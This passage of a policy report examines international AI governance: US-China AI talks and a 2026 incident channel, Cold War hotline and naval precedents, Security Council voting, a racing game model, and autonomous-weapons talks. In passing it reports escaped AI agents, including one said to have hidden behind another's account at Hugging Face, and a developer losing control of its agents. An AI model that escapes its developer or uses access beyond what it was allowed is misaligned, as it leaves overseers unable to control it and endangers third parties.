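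Concentrated power is the most serious of these concerns. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, because people would have no freer country to flee to or learn from. An AI regulator would be far from a world government, but a body that could license every large training run would decide who may build the most powerful technology of its time, and whoever captured that body would gain the same control. Kratsios made a commercial version of this argument in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that policies focused on safety and speculative risks entrench incumbents and shut developing countries out of the AI economy, according to New India Abroad.

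But his alternative also concentrates power. He told the same summit that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology without waiting to build everything at home, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In practice, this mostly means buying from American companies. The US government has already restricted foreign access to the best American models once, so a country that followed his advice could lose a system it depended on if Washington did so again.

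### How the position differs from Biden's

President Joe Biden's administration wanted national rules and shared international norms, and it promoted those norms at the UN and at the first AI summits. At home, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Kratsios later said that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

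Biden was also reluctant to share decisions. His government began the broad controls on chip sales to China in 2022, and in January 2025 it issued a "diffusion framework" that limited AI exports and put partners such as India in a second tier. Trump repealed the framework and promoted exports to friendly countries, but kept and later tightened the controls on China. Neither president offered to let an international body inspect an American laboratory. The main change is that Trump's officials treat UN texts as the start of something dangerous, whereas Biden's treated them as useful.

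The Trump administration leaves some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that officials were still talking to allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

### Why the two powers might have to agree first

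A separate argument for starting with the United States and China is that their companies build most frontier models, so these two governments can make a rule effective. If either stayed out, its developers could carry on as before, whatever other states agreed. Each government therefore needs some assurance that the other will take part before it accepts a burdensome limit.

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made this case in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wanted the United States and China to begin talks while only a few companies could build the most advanced systems, with a wider international order to follow. In September 2025 Thomas Friedman of *The New York Times*, drawing on ideas from the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, argued that the two countries had to develop a shared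 basis for trusting AI despite their rivalry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty also starts with the two countries, though it would stop far more development than Kissinger and Allison proposed.

The argument is strongest for limits on how companies train models, where the United States and China have the most to lose by acting alone. It is weaker for incident reporting or testing standards. Canada and Japan can tell each other about an escaped AI agent without waiting for China, and a shared reporting form they have already tested would be easier for China and the United States to adopt.

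### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive, and said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and said the UN should be the main channel for global governance of AI. The two sides announced no joint measures, and no second round followed before Biden left office.

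Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment was useful because it named one decision that a machine must never make. However, it did not specify how either side would prove compliance, and it did not cover the warning systems that might mislead the person deciding.

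### The incident channel of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the next AI talks in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. China's commerce ministry said the talks took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit, Trump and Xi then approved a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, differs from the American account mainly in what it calls the technology.

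| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A two-way channel for "super intelligence" incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
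| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

Neither version defines an incident. Before the summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. In November he said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The statements also do not specify whether a government must report a near miss, a stolen model, or an attack that harms only a third country.

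The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The victim might reasonably take the intrusion for the start of an attack by its rival. A message in the first few hours saying that the agent had escaped, what it was doing and how to block it could matter a great deal. The recipient would have to believe the message, which would be easier if the two sides had already exchanged accurate warnings about smaller incidents.

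Trump immediately limited expectations. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to "open it up" to China while the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two sides also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A separate military line would make sense, since the officer who needs to know that a strike has not begun probably does not work at the Treasury.

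### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep human judgment in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be more ambitious than a hotline and could help both countries find dangerous behaviour. But some tests for cyber or biological skills also reveal how to produce those skills, so the two sides would have to choose which methods to exchange.

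Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The agreement goes further than the 2024 nuclear statement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included it. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

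The wording leaves a lot undecided. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, observes that a commander might approve a whole operation and let software choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would carry out the understanding. Because the promise is oral and has no agreed definition, both sides can easily claim to have kept it.

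It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue, but neither appears to have published a result by early December. If the Shenzhen summit counted as the exchange, its main reported result on AI was the understanding that Bessent described. There is no public sign that the incident channel is working.

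The rivalry continued. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on computing power that Chinese entities rent from data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were dangerous and were behind any AI attack that people saw. He was wrong about the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents were American and the victim's defensive model was Chinese. An alert system will not work well if officials assume that the other side's models are always to blame.

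### The hotline of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly Washington and Moscow communicated. The Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's main messages, and both leaders sometimes used public radio broadcasts because that was faster. In June 1963 the two governments signed a short memorandum setting up a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

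The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of films. Each side wrote in its own language, and written messages gave translators time to work and reduced the risk of a careless remark. The memorandum and its annex specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit, the equipment and who would pay for which parts. Operators tested the link around the clock, and it was ready for use when war broke out in the Middle East in June 1967.

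On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flights for American entry into the Six-Day War. An AI alert would similarly be meant to explain a frightening event before the other side responds.

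The hotline worked because neither country had to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and both had just been badly frightened. The two governments had also settled the practical details, in the 1963 annex, before they needed the line. The AI channel has no published equivalent. A line is also useful only if officials at the other end have standing permission to answer, and existing US-China links have failed at tense moments. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

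### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's decks. An American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in May 1967. The navies wanted to avoid an accident that could kill sailors and perhaps start a fight, and in May 1972 their governments signed an agreement on incidents at sea.

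The agreement regulated how crews behaved and did not limit the size of either fleet. Ships had to stay clear of the other side's formations, avoid simulated attacks such as aiming guns at passing vessels, and use agreed signals to show what they were doing. Both governments agreed to warn mariners in advance of dangerous exercises. Naval officers met every year to review complaints, usually without publicity. Serious incidents became less common, and the agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

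The two navies faced equal danger and could see a violation from the deck. They also kept the yearly review among professionals, who had less reason than politicians to turn each complaint into a public quarrel. By contrast, the US-China maritime consultation agreement of 1998 provided for meetings but set few rules of conduct. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died.

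A similar AI agreement might bar each country's developers from testing agents against the other's hospitals, power networks or military systems. It could require a developer's agents to carry an identifying marker in their network traffic, and engineers from both sides could review near misses once a year. None of this would limit how capable a model could be. Identification would be the hard part because an escaped agent, unlike a warship flying a flag, might hide its origin or use someone else's account, as OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face.

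### From a two-power draft to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland began pressing the UN in 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. An eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, chaired jointly by the United States and the Soviet Union, held the detailed negotiations. The two powers each proposed a draft in 1965 and disagreed mainly about American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons.

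They settled this in private. The United States gave up the option of transferring weapons to a shared force, and the Soviet Union in practice accepted NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented separate but identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They added the article in January 1968 and submitted a joint text in March.

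Other states then helped shape the treaty. The drafts of August 1967 mentioned nuclear disarmament only in the preamble, and countries without the bomb, including Mexico, pressed for a binding article. The final treaty requires its members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith and strengthens the drafts' promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. The General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and states began signing it on 1 July.

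The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent for starting with an agreement between two powers, and it also shows the limits of that approach. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear-armed states, and the treaty let them keep their own weapons. France and China, which already had the bomb, stayed out until 1992, and India never joined. For AI, the United States and China could plausibly draft a text against helping terrorists build biological weapons and bring it to the UN. Limiting their own largest training runs would require an immediate sacrifice from both countries, which the 1968 treaty did not require of the two powers that drafted it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

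### Objections and what supporters can answer

A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out other countries. The September announcement would not require Washington to warn Canberra if another American agent entered an Australian website. Other countries are free to make their own arrangements, and Australia has started to. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that it agreed in November to hold an AI dialogue with China on safety, governance and applications. But if each of the other 191 UN members wanted a link to both Washington and Beijing, they would need 382 links. It would be much simpler for the two powers to copy their alerts to the existing UN directory of cyber contacts whenever a third country was affected.

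Either side can also withdraw from talks. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the discussion of escaped agents. In September the two governments extended their trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, by only two months.

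A treaty offers less protection against this than critics suggest. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments also break agreements without leaving them. The naval agreement lasted because both sides found it useful every year. The two governments could give the AI channel a better chance by moving it out of the trade talks and assigning it to technical staff on duty day and night.

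National rules have a different gap, because they do not apply to developers abroad. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic caused abroad with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. The essay also warns that a country falling behind in a race to superintelligence would have a strong incentive to cripple the leader's programme, perhaps by force. In that case, the lead that the American position relies on would itself be dangerous.

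Governments can influence some foreign companies through conditions on sales and limits on chip exports, but neither measure stops someone from running a stolen model. Bessent argues that American laboratories can best defend against hostile models by staying at the frontier. This is plausible for cyberattacks but much less convincing for an engineered virus.

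## Whether the five permanent members could agree

Even if the United States and China agreed on a limit for AI, Russia, Britain or France could still veto a Security Council resolution extending it to all countries. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, so a veto is most likely to come from the United States, China or Russia. The Council appears never to have voted on a draft resolution about AI, so the best available evidence of whether the five could agree is how the Council treated other subjects that were new to it.

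### How the Council handled other new subjects

The Council held its first emergency meeting on a public health crisis on 18 September 2014, when Ebola was spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. All fifteen members voted for Resolution 2177. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) reports that the resolution called the outbreak a threat to international peace and urged states to respond quickly and not to isolate the affected countries. Science's *U.N. Security Council passes historic resolution to confront Ebola* reports that 130 states co-sponsored it, more than any earlier Council resolution. The three governments wanted help, and the resolution requested doctors and supplies without imposing sanctions.

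In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that aid workers could reach the sick. The Council took until 1 July to support him, mainly because China wanted the resolution to mention the World Health Organization, but the United States, which accused the organisation of favouring China, refused. The final vote was unanimous, but agreement had taken more than three months in a fast-moving pandemic, even though the resolution required almost nothing of the permanent members.

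On 13 December 2021 the Council voted on a draft resolution from Ireland and Niger that would have made climate risk a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. Twelve members voted in favour, India voted against, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to "a generic, automatic connection between climate change and international security" (VOA). PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security* reports that 113 UN members supported the draft, but that its opponents said the subject belonged in broader bodies such as the UN climate convention.

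Some of these objections had substance. The Quincy Institute's *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* (2022) called it reasonable to worry that an unrepresentative Council might use climate to justify coercive intervention. In *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, Krampe expected the veto to delay recognition of climate security by only a year or two. Five years later, the Council still seems to have no general resolution on it.

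Estonia convened the Council's first formal meeting on cyber security on 29 June 2021. No member proposed a text, so there was no vote. Western members wanted states to follow existing law and voluntary norms, while Russia had long wanted a new treaty and preferred to keep the subject in a General Assembly working group it had helped to create. South Korea held another open debate on cyber threats in June 2024, also without a text. All five permanent members have military or intelligence services that break into foreign networks, which gives each of them a reason to prefer discussion to adopting a text.

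The vote on weapons in space on 24 April 2024 was the most hostile. The United States suspected Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution that repeated the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop weapons of mass destruction for use there. Russia and China proposed an amendment against all weapons in space, which failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Thirteen members then voted for the resolution, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called the resolution a cynical ploy and asked why it covered only some weapons. Russia's own draft failed in May by the same vote as the amendment.

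### What separated success from failure

The permanent members agreed most easily when a threat came from outside their own governments, the text did not affect their own programmes, and complying required little of them. The Ebola resolution met all three conditions, as did Resolution 1540, which passed unanimously. The space draft appeared to require little of Russia, which had accepted its main rule in 1967, but Russia saw the draft as an accusation about one of its own projects.

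COVID-19 shows that an outside threat does not always unite the permanent members. The United States and China argued about who was to blame for the virus, even though a virus has no nationality. An escaped AI agent would usually come from an identifiable company in one of those two countries, so the Council's response would probably look more like its response to COVID-19 than its response to Ebola.

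Russia vetoed the 2021 draft resolution on climate, although it restricted no weapons and imposed no emissions cuts. Russia opposed giving the Council a permanent new area of work with no obvious limit. A draft that declared AI in general a threat to peace would invite the same objection, while a draft about one kind of misuse or one incident would give Russia less to object to.

Relations between the great powers certainly matter, and with so few cases, they may explain the outcomes better than the contents of the texts do. But hostility does not rule out agreement on a narrow subject. Russia voted for the Ebola resolution in September 2014, six months after it annexed Crimea.

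The permanent members can still agree on terrorism. In a presidential statement on 11 September 2026, all fifteen Council members expressed deep concern about terrorists' use of new technologies, including drones, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports. The Council had adopted other such statements on terrorism in December 2022 and in 2025, although Global Issues called this one the first in five years. It is unclear whether the new statement mentions AI. The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* attributes a line about AI to the Council but calls the text a press statement, and Xinhua's summary has no such line. Members can agree that terrorists should not have a technology without agreeing on what anyone must do about it. The 2022 statement only asked a committee to consider non-binding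 principles on terrorists' use of technology, according to ThePrint.

### What the five members say about AI

| Permanent member | Stated position on AI | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|
| China | Stronger rules and cooperation, with equal weight on development and security | UN bodies open to every state, and talks with Washington |
| France | Capabilities should not outrun people's ability to control them | The UN, including the Council, and coalitions |
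| Russia | Each state decides how to keep humans in control | Specialised UN forums that work by consensus |
| United Kingdom | Rigorous testing, openness from companies and common standards | The G20 and the network of testing institutes |
| United States | No pause and no global governance | National law, and talks with individual governments |

Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said at the September 2026 meeting that his government did not want the Council to lead. He argued that Western states have too many seats there and might impose rules that protect their technological advantage, while Africa, Asia and Latin America would hardly be heard. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reports that he wanted military AI discussed in expert talks in Geneva and AI-assisted cyberattacks discussed in the Global Mechanism, the successor to the Assembly's cyber working group. He also thought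 it counterproductive to discuss AI only as a source of risk.

The complaint about seats is fair, and many developing countries share it. But Russia has not offered to give up its own permanent seat, and its demand for consensus would give it something close to a veto in the other forums too.

Russian diplomats take some of the dangers seriously. In September 2025 Dmitry Polyansky told the Council that a race to develop a technology nobody fully controls could create existential risks, as the arms race did, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*. Nebenzia took a narrower view in October 2026. He saw no convincing grounds for new preventive limits on military AI and said that technical progress threatens peace only when it falls into the wrong hands, as Mosregtoday, a Russian news site, reports. That view leaves room for rules about terrorists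 but very little for rules on loss of control, because an agent that has escaped its developer is dangerous without anyone possessing it.

Britain has grown more worried over the same period. In December 2024 its deputy ambassador wanted the Council to approach AI "decisively and optimistically" (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). By July 2026 Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper was warning governments not to wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, 2026). In September her successor, Ed Miliband, told the Council, "We can't say we haven't been warned," and said that developers need a system of assurance so that others can trust their models (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

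On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI might be approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also suspected that AI tools had helped someone carry out a recent attack on Britain's welfare department, according to 10 Downing Street.

None of these speeches asked the Council for a resolution. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" and pointed to its close ties with the United States, improving relations with the European Union and decent ones with China and India, the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards* reports. In the same speech, he accused Russian agencies of spreading disinformation. Russia is also a member of the G20, his chosen venue, and could block consensus there too. Britain's testing institute depends on American companies for access to models, so Britain is unlikely to sponsor a Council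 resolution that the United States opposes.

### Why two governments might race when both would prefer not to

Speeches don't reliably predict how a government would vote on a limit that went against its interests. A simple model helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to slow frontier development or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each side, and higher is better.

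| Choices | If racing alone is safe | If racing alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other slows down | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

Suppose one country can race safely while the other slows down. If China slows down, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better by one point either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Trust does not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a government that is certain its rival will slow down still gains by racing. Slowing down becomes the better choice only if racing carries a penalty of more than one point.

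If a lone racer also risks losing control of its own systems, winning the race is worth only 3, while slowing down together is worth 4. A government that expects its rival to slow down should then slow down too. One that expects its rival to race should still race, since racing together is worth 2 and slowing down alone is worth 1. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

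The choice now depends on how likely the other side is to slow down. If the chance is 70 per cent, slowing down is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 on average, and racing is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. At 30 per cent, the figures are 1.9 and 2.3, so racing is better. The two are equal at 50 per cent, and slowing down is better above that.

This difference affects the choice of venue. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties, and the Security Council cannot impose penalties on a permanent member that vetoes them. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs good reason to expect the other to show restraint. Inspections and regular contact might provide that reason even if the venue has no power to punish.

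Which example is closer to the truth depends on how likely the leading developer is to lose control of its systems, whether more time would reduce that chance, and how much a lead is worth. If the first country to build a far more capable system gained a lasting military advantage, that advantage might outweigh a moderate risk of disaster. A lead would be worth little if a rival could copy the system within months.

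President Trump's view that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma. So does Yann LeCun's 2024 statement to the Council that people would stay in control of such systems, although he was not arguing for a race. Yoshua Bengio's view is closer to the stag hunt. He told members in September 2026 that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further and holds that two racing powers would probably destroy themselves. If so, the value of racing together falls from 2 to below 1, and each power should slow down whatever the other does.

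The incidents of 2026 somewhat support Bengio's side, because a leading developer lost control of its own agents. But the damage was small compared with the advantage a government might expect from winning, so someone who already held Trump's view could reasonably keep it.

Both governments have to believe that racing is dangerous. If only Beijing believes it, Washington races anyway, and Beijing, expecting this, races too. Promises do not help much. In both examples a racer does better when its rival slows down, so even a government that intends to race has a reason to talk about restraint. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. That incentive is a reason to discount Chinese speeches on human control and Russian speeches on existential risk until the speakers accept some form of verification.

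The model leaves out that companies make many of the decisions, that governments can choose something between slowing and racing, and that the two sides face the same choice again every few months. Repetition should help, because a country can slow down a little and see how the other responds before it risks more.

### Three texts the Council might consider

A ban on the use of AI by non-state actors to build biological weapons has the best chance of agreement. It would target terrorists, leave the permanent members' own programmes alone and mostly repeat duties states already have. Xinhua reports that Dario Amodei proposed it to the Council as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. Nebenzia's remark about the wrong hands suggests that Russia might support it too. Even the Trump administration has shown interest in the subject. The president told the General Assembly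 in September 2025 that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system.

The greatest obstacle is a dispute over Russia's claim that the United States supported military biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Washington denies. In November 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate, and only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia could try to add the accusation to a draft on AI and biology. The United States might also dislike any requirement that developers test their models, because that would look like global regulation of its companies. If the sponsors left out both subjects, agreement would be more likely than not, but the text would condemn misuse and do little about the models that make it easier.

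Agreement on incident notification is less certain. Altman, Amodei and Bengio all asked the Council for some form of it. Javan Online, an Iranian news site, reports that Guterres asked on 24 November for direct lines of communication to prevent miscalculation. The United States and China have already promised each other a channel. A voluntary request to warn affected states would place little burden on the permanent members, and there is perhaps an even chance they would accept it in a presidential statement if the wording stayed short.

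A binding duty is much less likely. Governments would worry about admitting that a company had lost control of a system, and about revealing an intelligence operation that used one. They would insist on a national security exception, which any state could then invoke for an awkward incident. More ambitious demands would reduce the chances further. According to Xinhua, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents did. These records would be very useful to both investigators and rival intelligence services.

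The permanent members have almost no chance of agreeing to limit frontier AI development at present. The threat comes largely from their own companies, which a limit would directly restrict, possibly at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in lost investment. The United States would have strong reason to veto such a resolution. China might leave the veto to the United States and take credit for restraint without having to restrict its own companies.

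A serious disaster could change these calculations, as supporters hope, particularly if it convinced Washington and Beijing that racing endangered their own countries. But it could also persuade each government that it must never let the other win the race. Cooper's comparison with Hiroshima should make supporters cautious, because after the bombing the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb programme and the Baruch Plan failed.

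A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, even while it keeps saying that it dislikes international rules. For the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, an American abstention might be more realistic to aim for than American support.

### Ways round a veto

When a permanent member will not abstain, other states still have a few options. The simplest is to keep to procedural decisions, which cannot be vetoed. On 31 January 2022 Russia tried to stop a Council meeting about its troops near Ukraine. Ten members voted to hold the meeting, Russia and China voted against and three abstained, so it went ahead. Nine members could put an AI incident on the agenda in the same way, or invite the developer's chief executive to answer questions. They could not compel the executive to attend, nor could they order the company to do anything.

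The permanent members have claimed since 1945 that they can also veto the decision on whether a disputed question is procedural. Diplomats call this the double veto. Permanent members have rarely used it since the 1950s, but one could revive it if other governments tried to create an AI committee with real powers and called the decision procedural.

A second route goes through the General Assembly. In November 1950, after the Soviet Union had blocked Council action on Korea, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under it, if a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency special session for this purpose, and no state can veto the request.

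The Suez crisis of 1956 is the best example of what this can achieve. Britain and France, which were preparing to join Israel's invasion of Egypt, vetoed resolutions calling for a ceasefire. The Assembly then met in emergency session, called for a ceasefire and created the first UN peacekeeping force. British and French troops left by the end of the year, though in large part because of American financial pressure on Britain. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

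For AI, the Assembly could recommend that states refuse to buy models from developers that reject independent testing, or stop supplying chips to a particular project. This would give some political cover to governments willing to act. But the United States, the strongest power, supported the majority at Suez and is the member most likely to cast the veto on frontier AI. Few countries would cut themselves off from American models because the Assembly recommended it.

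The weakest procedure is the debate that the General Assembly must hold after every veto, under a 2022 rule that Liechtenstein proposed. The Assembly invites the vetoing state to speak first, but the state can decline. The Assembly debated Russia's space veto on 6 May 2024, and later that year it adopted a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space over Russia's opposition. Neither the debate nor the resolution required Russia to let anyone examine the satellite that worried the United States.

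## What the talks on autonomous weapons show about reaching binding rules

The talks on autonomous weapons, which began in Geneva in 2014, work by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In the Security Council, only the five permanent members have that power. The talks are the longest test of whether a consensus forum can produce binding rules on AI. After twelve years, they have produced a good deal of shared language but no treaty.

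### Why the subject went to a consensus forum

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. After someone activates it, it relies on its sensors and a stored description of what to hit. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone does not count if a person chooses the target. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Few governments want to ban these guns, which made it hard to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons.

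In 2013 campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots, and a UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, asked states to halt work on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. Later that year governments took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and in 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had put them into general use. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons hoped to do the same with them.

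The Convention's members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, so a protocol there could bind the armies most likely to build the weapons. Nothing could pass without those governments' agreement, which is why they could safely accept talks in Geneva and also why the talks later stalled. The members last tightened the rules on a weapon in 1996, when they amended the protocol on mines. In 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but it doesn't restrict any weapon.

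### The talks from 2014 to September 2026

The members held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held accountable. The principles do not specify how much control a person must have, which was the main question.

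At the Convention's review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, and the members agreed only to keep talking. The following March, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to the expert group's agenda, and the group had to spend much of its session in informal meetings.

In 2023 the members gave the group the new task of writing the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. Under its two tiers, states would ban autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully and restrict the rest, for example by limiting their types of target, area of operation and operating time. In September 2025, 42 states said the text was good enough to start negotiations.

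The Dutch foreign minister announced on 5 September 2026 that all 128 members had reached consensus in the expert group, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Reaching consensus required concessions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Many supporters of a treaty consider requiring that check its main purpose.

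### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

The conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the group's text. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Fifty countries, led by Ireland, had already proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The United States proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines.

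Russia objected on the first day to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. This forced the members to meet informally while they argued about procedure. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed task for the next two years then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, but his account of the drafts is the most detailed available.

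| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
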